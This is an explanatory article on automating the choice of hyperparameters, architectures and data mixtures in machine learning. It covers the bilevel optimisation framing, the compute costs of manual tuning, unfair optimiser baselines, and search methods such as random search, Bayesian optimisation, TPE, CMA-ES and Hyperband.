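# Automating the choice of hyperparameters, architectures and training data in machine learning

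## Decisions about how to learn, stated as an optimisation problem

Machine learning builds programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Such a program, called a model, contains numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Before training starts, somebody has to decide how large the model should be, how its parts connect, which examples to train it on and in what proportions, and how big each adjustment should be. Ordinary training doesn't change these decisions, but the quality of the finished model depends heavily on them. Hyperparameter optimisation and the related fields of architecture search, data selection and meta-learning use algorithms to make them.

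People still do much of this work by hand. In Google's *deep learning tuning playbook*, five researchers and engineers complain of an "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork", and add that experts admit they may not be able to justify some of what they do. Automating this work starts with specifying exactly which decisions have to be made.

### How training works

Take a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts; write them together as θ. A loss function measures how bad the model's prediction is on a given example. Training usually starts from random parameters and repeats one small operation, the gradient step. The procedure draws a random batch B of examples and computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the loss on that batch fastest. Then it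 moves θ a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η · g(θ_old; B)

This rule is called mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, which *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018) describes as the basis of the dominant training algorithms. Popular variants such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients.

The learning rate, η, is the size of the step. The batch size is the amount of data in B. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages very large weights. A learning-rate schedule changes η during training, commonly with a short rise followed by a decline. Width is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and depth is the number of layers. Developers split text into words and word fragments called tokens, and measure the amount of training data in tokens. Validation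 loss is the loss on examples kept out of training, and it estimates how well the model will do on new data.

Two research teams each published the settings they used to train a model of about one billion parameters, one in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) and the other in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

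| Setting | *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps* | *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (layers) | 16 | 36 |
| Width | 2,048 | 1,536 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Batch size (tokens) | about 0.5 million | about 2.1 million |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Schedule | cosine-shaped decline after warm-up | constant, then decline over the final 10% |

One network is more than twice as deep as the other, and the batch sizes differ by a factor of four. Some of this may be deliberate, since the teams had different purposes. But neither list proves that its values are the best ones, and the shared weight decay of 0.1 could as easily be a convention as the best choice. Bigger projects also have longer lists. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose 7-billion-parameter version was trained in three stages, of 5.93 trillion, 100 billion and 50 billion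 tokens, each with its own settings.

### One optimisation inside another

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use a compact notation for the whole situation. Let z be a list of the decisions about training that are open to change. Let A be the training algorithm, so that A(z) is the model that comes out when training runs under the decisions z. Let φ be a function that scores a finished model, typically by its validation loss. The task is then to find the z that makes

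f(z) = φ(A(z))

as small as possible. Computing A(z) is itself an optimisation, since training searches for parameters θ with low training loss. Hence there are two loops. The inner loop trains the model with z fixed. The outer loop looks at the score and changes z. One pass through the inner loop to test one z, whether a full or a shortened training run, is a trial.

Training twice with the same z can give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines its outer objective as an average over this randomness. The score φ does not have to be a loss. Engineers tuning AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, scored each configuration by its win rate against a copy with fixed baseline settings, according to the book-length survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini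 and colleagues, 2024).

Why keep two loops at all? Gradient descent already adjusts billions of parameters, and it might seem simpler to let it adjust z along with them. A standard example from Franceschi and colleagues shows what goes wrong. Suppose training minimises

J(θ, λ) = L_train(θ) + λ · R(θ)

where L_train is the loss on the training data, R(θ) is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. R is never negative. So whatever θ is, lowering λ never raises J, and it lowers J whenever the penalty is above zero. Minimising J over both at once drives λ to the smallest permitted value. In their example the permitted range runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and the answer is 10⁻⁵ for every training set one could feed in. But λ exists to stop the model from fitting accidents of its training data, and the harm from a λ that is too small only appears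 on other data. The outer loop has to score models on examples that the inner loop did not use.

The same reasoning applies to the search itself. A search that tries hundreds of configurations and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss will partly select for luck on that validation set. An unbiased estimate of the chosen configuration's quality requires a third set of examples, the test set, that neither training nor the search has used.

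### What goes into z

In the simplest case, z holds two numbers, such as a learning rate and a weight decay. It can also hold a separate learning rate for each training step, which gives it length T for a run of T steps. It can also include architectural choices such as depth, width and the types of layer, as well as the initial weights and even the form of the update rule.

Choosing training data is less obviously an optimisation problem, but a training set drawn from n candidate examples can be described by n zeros and ones, where a one means "include". Calian and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one within each batch, and multiply each example's gradient by its weight, so an example with weight near zero barely affects the model. This step, called a continuous relaxation, turns a choice among subsets into a choice of numbers that a method can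 change gradually. A coarser version describes only the mixture, the share of training text that comes from each source. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) puts these shares in the same list as the model's settings.

They had a reason for joining the two. The best data mixture depends on how one configures the model, and the best configuration depends on the mixture, so tuning either alone means tuning it against a guess about the other. Optimiser settings interact too, and in one case the algebra is short. Momentum is a variant of the gradient step that adds to each gradient a fraction γ of the previous accumulated step. A gradient computed once then contributes η at its own step, ηγ at the next, ηγ² after that, and over a long run

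η + ηγ + ηγ² + … = η / (1 − γ)

With momentum γ = 0.9 and learning rate η, the effective learning rate is 10η. Raising γ to 0.95 makes it 20η, which has the same long-run effect as doubling η. Someone who finds a good η and then tunes γ therefore changes the effective learning rate unintentionally. Other interactions follow no such formula. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* reports, after training 168,160 models, that the best settings did not consistently follow any simple relationship with batch size, and that the popular rule of scaling the learning rate in proportion to batch size failed on some problems.

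Terminology varies between authors. A hyperparameter is usually a setting of the training process fixed outside ordinary training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. "Meta-parameter" is broader and covers any adjustable decision about how a system learns, including data weights and the update rule. Engstrom and colleagues use it in roughly this sense. *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* uses "metaparameters" for what most people call hyperparameters, because "hyperparameter" already has a meaning in Bayesian statistics. For Calian and colleagues, the meta-parameters are the internal weights of a second network that rates training examples. A taxonomy in *BORE* (2021), a paper on a search method, classes a network's weights as "hyperparameters" and its depth as a "meta-hyperparameter". It is safer to check what an author includes in z than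 to rely on the term.

### Why the outer problem is hard

The first obstacle is the amount of computation required, since finding the value of f at a single point takes a training run. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, a model with 170 million parameters took 16 hours to train on four GPUs, and the model with 3.4 billion took 159 hours on eight. Chen and colleagues give the example of a budget of 50,000 training steps, which is enough for only 50 configurations if a full run takes 1,000 steps.

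Scores are noisy, so one trial each cannot reliably rank two configurations that differ by less than the run-to-run variation. Averaging over k repeats takes k times the compute but reduces the random error only by a factor of √k. The amount of noise can also vary between configurations. For *BoLT*, a set of test problems for tuning methods, Chew, Hemachandra and colleagues (2026) evaluated 100 data mixtures five times each and built a version of the problem in which the amount of noise depends on the mixture.

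The shape of the search space also restricts the choice of method. A network can have 12 or 13 layers but not 12.5, and there is no midpoint between two types of layer, which rules out methods that need to move smoothly through the space. Some settings exist only if others take certain values. For example, the width of the ninth layer is a setting only if the network has at least nine layers.

Some configurations crash. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned the training script of a language model of about 50 million parameters, with five minutes of training per trial. When they drew configurations at random from the search space, the set of configurations a method may propose, 56% ran out of memory. A crashed run has no validation score, so they gave it a score of 100, while working runs scored about 1. This penalty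 steers a search method away from configurations that crash, but it doesn't distinguish those that slightly exceeded the memory limit from those that far exceeded it.

Their script also serves for a count of how large these spaces are. It exposes 14 settings: four learning rates for different groups of parameters, two batch sizes, weight decay, three numbers that shape the schedule, and four choices about architecture. Suppose one allows just three values for each, low, middle and high. The number of combinations is

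3¹⁴ = 4,782,969

At five minutes each, trying every combination in the grid on one GPU would take about 45 years. Ferreira and colleagues gave each search method 24 hours, enough for 288 full trials, or 0.006% of the grid. The grid is also crude, because three values hardly cover the permitted range for one of the learning rates, which spans a factor of 200. If each run took as long as those of the 3.4-billion-parameter model above, the full search would take roughly 87,000 years on eight GPUs.

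The search space for data selection is far larger. Each of n candidate examples is either included or left out, which gives 2ⁿ possible training sets, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. A pool of 100 examples already allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ training sets, and the pools for language models hold many millions of documents.

Nobody can enumerate such spaces, so a method has to exploit some regularity in f, and there often is some. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model (trained an existing model further) on varying data mixtures, its accuracy on school mathematics problems changed fairly smoothly with the mixture, so the result for one mixture helped predict the results for similar ones. Where z is continuous and the training code can be inspected, one can also compute the derivative of f with respect to z, called the metagradient. But Chen and colleagues also found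 that accuracy fell as training went on under poor data mixtures, so judging a configuration by its first few steps can be misleading. Practitioners mostly settle for a clear improvement on their current settings within a fixed budget, rather than seeking the true minimum.

### What deployment adds

So far the training data and the score have stayed fixed, but a developer who puts a model into a product usually retrains it as new data arrive and old data go stale. Since A(z) depends on the data as well as on z, a change in the data changes f, and the previous best z may no longer be the best. The developer then has to choose between running a new search and keeping the old z. Data can also drift between retrainings, while the model is in use.

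Chen and colleagues also have a different kind of score in mind, such as user ratings or engagement. A developer observes these only after releasing a model and can use them only in the next round of training, and no formula connects a user's rating to the learning rate.

Usually there are several scores to optimise. A model on a phone should be accurate, answer quickly and fit in memory, and its errors should not fall mainly on one group of people. One data-mixture problem from Chew and colleagues has three scores, for following instructions, mathematics and programming. Averaging them gives the outer loop a single number to optimise, but it treats a point gained in mathematics as making up for a point lost in programming. The alternative is to look for the Pareto front, the set of configurations for which no other configuration is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.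 A developer can also turn a goal into a constraint, and look for the most accurate model that answers within a tenth of a second, for example. Somebody still has to choose a point on the front or set the time limit.

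## What choosing by hand costs

Choosing settings by hand takes compute and people's time, and poor choices produce worse models. It can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. If they tune a new method more carefully than the method they compare it with, the new one may appear better even when it isn't.

### Compute and expert time

AI companies rarely disclose how much of their compute goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They compared each company's total spending on research and development compute with the cost of its final training runs, the runs that produced released models.

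| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

So 77% to 90% of the money went to something other than final runs. That is an upper limit on the cost of choosing settings, and the true cost is probably much lower, because the figure also covers synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments also tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. The estimates also rest on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI, the research group that made them, relied on press reports about investor documents for its OpenAI figures, and had to guess that the company spreads its research compute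 costs over two years. Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with no separate figure for experiments.

Academic projects sometimes report their total compute. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) used about 4,000 GPU-days, of which the published experiments took 2,000 to 2,500. The other 38% to 50% went to unpublished work, such as exploratory runs.

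Figures for expert time are scarcer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts the pay of research staff alongside hardware and energy, but that pay covers all their work, and nobody seems to have published the hours spent on tuning alone. The time spent waiting for results can be estimated, though. In a common procedure, coordinate descent, an engineer holds all settings but one fixed, tries several values for that one, keeps the best and moves on to the next. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eight settings of AdamW this way. AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The engineer can test different values of one setting at the same time on separate machines, but can't start on the next setting until those results are in. If a run takes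 16 hours, like the 170-million-parameter model in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps*, one pass over eight settings takes 128 hours, or more than five days, and if the pass changed anything, the engineer needs another.

### Performance lost to inherited settings

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, start from the observation that a language model's loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

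L ∝ C^(−α)

where α may be as low as 0.05. For small changes this gives

ΔC / C ≈ −(1/α) · ΔL / L

A 2% change in loss is then worth 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40% of the compute. (Without the small-change approximation it is closer to 50%.)

Copied settings can easily cause a gap of that size. The training recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 has a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models, and many later researchers adopted it. When Wen and colleagues tuned only that number for a model of about 100 million parameters, training became up to twice as fast. The best value they found for AdamW at 130 million parameters was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value. But 0.008 isn't a safe default either, since the best learning rate tends to fall as models get wider. At 1.2 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.008 gave a final loss of 7.347, against 2.905 for 0.002.

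Other conventions do less harm but are widespread. Many developers lower the learning rate to 10% of its peak by the end of training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got significantly better results by lowering it to 1%.

### False conclusions about optimisers

AdamW changes the weights θ at each step by the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · θ_old

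Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly these averages change. Dividing by √v gives each parameter its own step size. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, and often reported that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Yet by 2025 few large developers had switched. Wen and colleagues suspected that weak baselines explained much of the reported speedups, and tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They used one to eight times as much training data as the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

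For each optimiser, they ran coordinate descent over all its settings at six combinations of model size and data, accepting a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. Their records list nine settings for AdamW, 13 for Soap and 14 for Muon. At six further combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had moved: learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and just the learning rate for Muon. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted formulas to these 12 results and used the predicted settings.

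They defined speed-up as

s = D_AdamW / D_new

where D_new is the amount of data the new optimiser used, and D_AdamW is the amount AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss, according to a curve fitted to its results. No optimiser exceeded 1.4. The best were Muon, Soap and other matrix-based methods, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix by matrix multiplication, where AdamW rescales each number separately. Their advantage was about 1.3 on the mid-sized models and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. On a set of standard tests it disappeared: the largest models averaged 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon.

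| Optimiser | Earlier claim | Result in Wen and colleagues | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | no significant gain below 0.5 billion parameters | low learning rate for AdamW |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average | similar baseline to Sophia's |
| Muon | 1.3× to 2× | up to 1.4×, falling to 1.1× | in the 2× claim, a low learning rate for AdamW |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.2× to 1.3× at 300 and 520 million | small difference; its developers had tuned AdamW separately |

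Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best value in their set-up was far below the best value with proper shuffling. Others then used a similar baseline, and several also reported a 2× speed-up over it.

Comparing optimisers at the same settings can be unfair because their best settings differ. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW, even though their update rules are similar. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS. Wen and colleagues also found that loss curves can cross as the learning rate declines, so the optimiser that is ahead partway through training may not be ahead at the end.

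Semenov and colleagues published a second large benchmark in the same month. They trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned the learning rate extensively for every optimiser and also varied weight decay, warm-up and schedule. They also tuned settings specific to each method, two for AdamW and four each for Muon and AdEMAMix, an AdamW variant with an extra, slower average of past gradients. In one test they compared AdamW with Soap, first under the settings that popular training software supplies and then under better-tuned ones. Soap did better under the supplied settings, and AdamW did better under the tuned ones.

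Both benchmarks show that tuning can decide the result, but their rankings of optimisers differ despite careful work and thousands of runs. AdEMAMix and MARS led in Semenov and colleagues' tests at 720 million parameters, while Muon clearly beat MARS in Wen and colleagues' benchmark. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, since most of Semenov and colleagues' experiments used much smaller batches. They also point out that they tried higher learning rates and tuned two of Muon's learning rates separately.

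Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used theoretical rules to rescale the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, Soap and a related method, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged as the model grew, the advantage quickly vanished.

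The records of Wen and colleagues show signs of this problem. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked their predicted settings with a full sweep only for AdamW. They tried 20 configurations for AdamW, two for Muon and one for Soap. With the smallest amount of data, Soap's single run ended at a loss of 2.940, worse than AdamW's 2.905, although Soap had beaten AdamW at every smaller model size. Poor settings seem a more likely cause than a weakness in Soap. However, Qiu and colleagues used small batches and only 20 tokens per parameter, so their result doesn't directly contradict the 1.1 measured with eight times as much data.

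Later work has not settled the size of the advantage. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), ordinary Muon is again about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but a new variant is 20% to 30% faster. At 8 billion parameters, the variant also reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so it's hard to know how much of that gap would remain after a proper search. It seems fairly safe to say that matrix-based optimisers help, and that a 2× gain over a well-tuned AdamW is unlikely at these sizes.

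Unequal tuning made comparisons unreliable before the current optimisers appeared. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tuned several architectures with an automatic search and found that the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer ones that had supposedly overtaken it. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2018) showed that hyperparameters, random seeds and the choice of software could change results enough to make comparisons unreliable. Wen and colleagues summarise a 2021 re-evaluation of optimisers by Schmidt and colleagues as finding that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups.

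Papers on new optimisers still vary in how well they tune their baselines. *OLion* (2026) reports faster training than AdamW and Muon on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but mostly ran those two with "standard defaults". *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds AdEMAMix consistently worse than a new method, but did not search over AdEMAMix's settings. By contrast, *FlexGrad* (2026) tuned learning rate, weight decay and β₂ for both its own optimiser and AdamW on a 1-billion-parameter model, and the two reached essentially the same loss. This doesn't prove that OLion's gains would vanish against tuned baselines, particularly since FlexGrad's main claimed benefit is stability at high learning rates. But of the three, only the FlexGrad comparison gives much evidence of how a new method compares with a tuned AdamW.

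Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimisers, asks researchers to give competing methods comparable tuning budgets, to report details such as numerical precision and gradient clipping, and to measure running time and memory as well as loss. Readers need to know which values the researchers tried for each setting and how many trials each method received. If the best learning rate for the baseline was the highest one tried, for example, the search probably stopped too early. Results should come from the end of training and from more than one model size. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) warns that short runs can give an incomplete picture of how optimisers compare over longer ones.

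### Whether good defaults are enough

The argument for automation is that people have too many decisions to keep remaking by hand. New optimisers often add settings, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that developers typically have to retune AdEMAMix's settings at each model size. The best settings also depend on one another and on the length of training. Semenov and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.5 beat 0.1 in short runs, but 0.1 was better in long ones. The data matter too. In Sophia's case, better shuffling alone would have changed the best learning rate. A person who has to retune after every such change will be tempted to keep the old values, whereas a program can repeat the search each time and record what it tried. Automation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because someone still chooses the search space and can choose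 one that suits the method they favour.

There is decent evidence for the opposing view, that good defaults and a few settings chosen by an expert are enough. Wen and colleagues found that only some settings matter much, and that most of those keep the same best value as models grow. In their sweep of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the central configuration had a loss of 2.905, and the best of 19 alternatives reached 2.904. Shrinking ε by 15 orders of magnitude raised the loss by 0.002, while switching off weight decay raised it by 0.041. An expert who knows which settings matter can therefore ignore many of the others. Semenov and colleagues also confirmed some conventional choices, such as a weight decay of 0.1 for long runs and a warm-up of about 2,000 steps.

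Automatic methods can also fail. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey and benchmark, warns that an automatic rule may do worse than a fixed schedule tuned with enough trials. Prodigy, an optimiser meant to make tuning the learning rate unnecessary, diverged in small-batch tests by Semenov and colleagues when they raised β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9999. Prodigy also uses β₂ to set its learning rate automatically, and a correction to the formula stopped the divergence.

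Defaults work well for someone who trains a familiar architecture with a familiar optimiser, on similar data and at a similar size to the runs that produced the defaults. Those runs were often large sweeps, so the defaults themselves took compute to find. Defaults are much less suitable for comparing methods, because a poorly chosen setting can change the loss by more than the methods differ. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla ratio, Muon's loss was 2.748 and AdamW's was 2.752, a gap of 0.004. At the same model size but with less data, doubling AdamW's learning rate from its best value raised the loss by 0.011. A new optimiser also has no established defaults.

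For a single large run, whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much compute each trial uses. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters it grows with the square of model size. Twenty trials on a 130-million-parameter model then use about 23% as much compute as one run at 1.2 billion. That is worthwhile to avoid a learning rate that wastes half the compute, but not for a 10% gain, unless the developer will reuse the settings. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same 20 trials use 0.7% as much compute as the final run, so even a 1% saving would justify them. This assumes that settings found at 130 million parameters still work at 7 billion, and the learning rate of 0.008 already failed at 1.2 billion.

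## Searching by repeated trials

Black-box search is tuning that uses only the configurations tried and their scores. It needs no derivatives and no access to the training code, so a single search can cover a learning rate, a number of layers and a choice between two optimisers. Its methods differ in how much they use the results of earlier trials, and the two simplest, grid search and random search, do not use them at all.

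### Grid search and random search

In grid search, the user picks a few values for each setting and tries every combination. With k values for each of d settings, this takes kᵈ trials, so the grid usually has to be coarse. For example, 60 trials over six settings allow only about 60^(1/6) ≈ 2 values per setting, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). The user also has to fix the grid's size beforehand. Refining it later is complicated, as *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) points out, whereas a random search can simply continue.

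Random search draws each setting independently from a range that the user specifies, so 60 trials test 60 different values of every setting. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio argued in 2012 that this is why random search often beats a grid, because performance tends to depend on only a few of the settings. For example, if there are two settings and only the learning rate matters, a 3 × 3 grid uses nine trials to test three learning rates. If the good learning rates fill a tenth of the range and could lie anywhere in it, the grid has about a 30% chance of finding one. Nine random trials have a chance of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

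Similar reasoning gives a rule of thumb for the budget. Suppose any configuration in the best 5% of the search space would be good enough. Each random trial misses that region with probability 0.95, so the probability that at least one of 60 trials hits it is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of settings doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how good the best 5% of configurations are. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case where a configuration is good only if m settings all fall in the correct half of their ranges, so good configurations fill 2⁻ᵐ of the space. With three such settings, 23 trials are enough for a 95% chance of finding a good configuration, but with ten it takes more than 3,000. The quality of the best 5% also depends on how one draws the values. Uniform draws of a learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ put 90% of the trials above 0.01. Users therefore normally draw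 the logarithm of the learning rate uniformly, which gives each factor of ten a quarter of the trials.

Random draws can leave gaps. If four random points are drawn in a square divided into quarters, the probability that every quarter gets one is only 4!/4⁴, about 9%. Quasi-random methods spread the trials more evenly. Latin hypercube sampling, for example, divides the range of each setting into n equal intervals and places exactly one of n trials in each interval. Franceschi and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which quasi-random sequences consistently beat plain random search on deep-learning problems.

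### Using past results to choose the next trial

Bayesian optimisation uses the completed trials to decide what to try next. After a few initial trials, often random ones, it repeats a cycle:

1. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical approximation of the function from configuration to score, to all the results so far.
2. Use the surrogate to predict a score for untested configurations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
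3. Combine the two with an acquisition function, which rates how worthwhile a trial would be.
4. Train the configuration with the highest rating and add its score to the results.

The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar configurations have similar scores, and a function called the kernel defines what counts as similar. Its prediction for a configuration z is a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z), which is small near completed trials and large far away from them. A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If β is the lowest loss so far, expected improvement is the average of max(β − loss, 0) over the predicted distribution, which works out as

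EI(z) = σ(z) · [ν Φ(ν) + φ(ν)], where ν = (β − μ(z)) / σ(z)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density.

Suppose the lowest loss so far is 3.00. Configuration A has a predicted loss of 2.99 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so ν = 1 and the expected improvement is 0.0108. Configuration B has a predicted loss of 3.02, worse than the current best, but a standard deviation of 0.05, so ν = −0.4 and the expected improvement is 0.0115. B is narrowly the better trial because it has some chance of a large gain, even though its probability of any improvement is only 34%, compared with 84% for A.

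When Franceschi and colleagues tuned two settings of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, Bayesian optimisation consistently beat random search over 50 random seeds. But Gaussian processes have trouble with categorical settings and with settings that exist only when another setting has certain values. Their computing time also grows with the cube of the number of trials. Since each proposal depends on earlier results, it's harder to run many trials at once. One workaround is to treat each unfinished trial as if it had returned its predicted score, so that the next proposal tries different settings.

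The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) avoids some of these problems by modelling where the good configurations lie instead of predicting scores. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the steps. TPE sorts the completed trials by score and puts the best fraction γ in one group and the rest in another. It estimates a probability density for each group, l(z) for the better one and g(z) for the worse one. Then it draws some candidates from l and trains the one with the highest ratio l(z)/g(z). By Bayes' rule, the probability that z belongs to the better group is

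γ l(z) / (γ l(z) + (1 − γ) g(z))

TPE picks the candidate with the highest l(z)/g(z), which is the one most likely to join the better group. Its inventors described it as maximising expected improvement, but Watanabe explains that under TPE's assumptions this is equivalent to maximising the probability of improvement. TPE therefore tends to search close to configurations that have already done well. How strongly it does so depends on γ, the fraction of trials placed in the better group. On one standard test function, TPE took about 500 trials to find the best region when the better group was a fixed fraction of all trials, but about 100 when the group grew only with the square root of their number.

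TPE easily handles categorical and conditional settings, and the computation needed to build its model grows only linearly with the number of trials. Two popular tuning libraries, Hyperopt and Optuna, offer it. Researchers have since compared it with language models that propose settings.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a normal distribution over configurations and moves it towards the better ones. The distribution has a mean m, a step size s and a covariance matrix C. The mean is the centre of the search and the step size is its overall width. The covariance matrix gives its shape, including which settings should change together. In each round, CMA-ES draws n configurations

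zᵢ = m + s · yᵢ, with yᵢ drawn from the normal distribution N(0, C)

It trains and ranks all the configurations, then sets the new mean to a weighted average of the best. Two updates to C, which *A Systematic Comparison Study on Hyperparameter Optimisation of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls rank-μ and rank-one, make successful directions more likely in the next round. The rank-μ update uses the steps yᵢ of the best configurations, and the rank-one update uses the path of the mean over several rounds. For example, if a higher learning rate works only with a longer warm-up, C can change so that the two tend to rise together in new samples. A separate rule increases s when successive moves of the mean point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out.

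Only the ranking matters, so giving a crashed run a score of 10 or 100 has the same effect. All n trials in a round can also run at once. Cosmologists used CMA-ES in *Dark Quest II* (2026) to tune a neural network that predicts how matter clusters in the universe. They chose it because their settings interacted strongly, their scores were noisy and they wanted to train configurations in batches.

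The best of these methods depends partly on the number of trials. In *CMA-ES for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2016) tuned 19 settings of a network that recognises handwritten digits. When trials ran one after another for five minutes each, TPE did best, and the Gaussian-process methods did no better than random draws. With 30 GPUs in parallel and 30 minutes per trial, CMA-ES overtook TPE after about 200 trials. After 100 trials, the Gaussian-process software needed about half an hour to propose the next 30 configurations, as long as it took to train them. As a rough guide, Loshchilov and Hutter say that Bayesian optimisation often does best with fewer than about ten trials per setting, and CMA-ES with more. But their comparison was preliminary and used a single, fairly easy dataset.

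### Stopping poor trials early

The methods described so far train every configuration to the end. Successive halving instead gives all configurations a little training, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. Despite the name, it often keeps a third of them in each round. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a full run takes 81 passes over the training data.

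| Round | Configurations | Units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| All | | | 405 |

Training all 81 configurations fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times as many as the 405 used here. Those 405 units would be enough for only five full runs. The total is 405 if every round starts training from scratch, but it falls to 297 if the survivors continue from their saved weights.

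One unit of training may be too little to tell good configurations from bad ones. According to Li and colleagues, if the final losses of two configurations differ by Δ, one can safely tell them apart once each loss is less than Δ/2 from its final value. Configurations that have similar final losses or converge slowly therefore need more training before they can be compared reliably.

Nobody knows beforehand how much training is enough to judge a configuration, so Hyperband runs several versions of successive halving, called brackets. In the example, the other brackets start with 27 configurations at 3 units each, 9 at 9, 6 at 27 and 5 at 81. The last bracket is plain random search. Together the five brackets test 128 configurations using 1,701 units, as much training as 21 full runs.

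Running all the brackets takes more computation than running only the best one, but the best bracket varies by problem. For a small digit-recognition network, the bracket that started with 27 configurations was best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. On two other image datasets, the most aggressive bracket was clearly best. Across three image datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, but on one of them a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule outperformed Hyperband.

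Successive halving can also leave machines idle, because every trial in a round has to finish before any can move on. An asynchronous version, ASHA, promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks among the top third, say, of those that have completed the same round so far. It may promote some configurations too early, but it keeps all the machines busy. (Population-based training goes further and copies the weights of leading runs into those that have fallen behind.)

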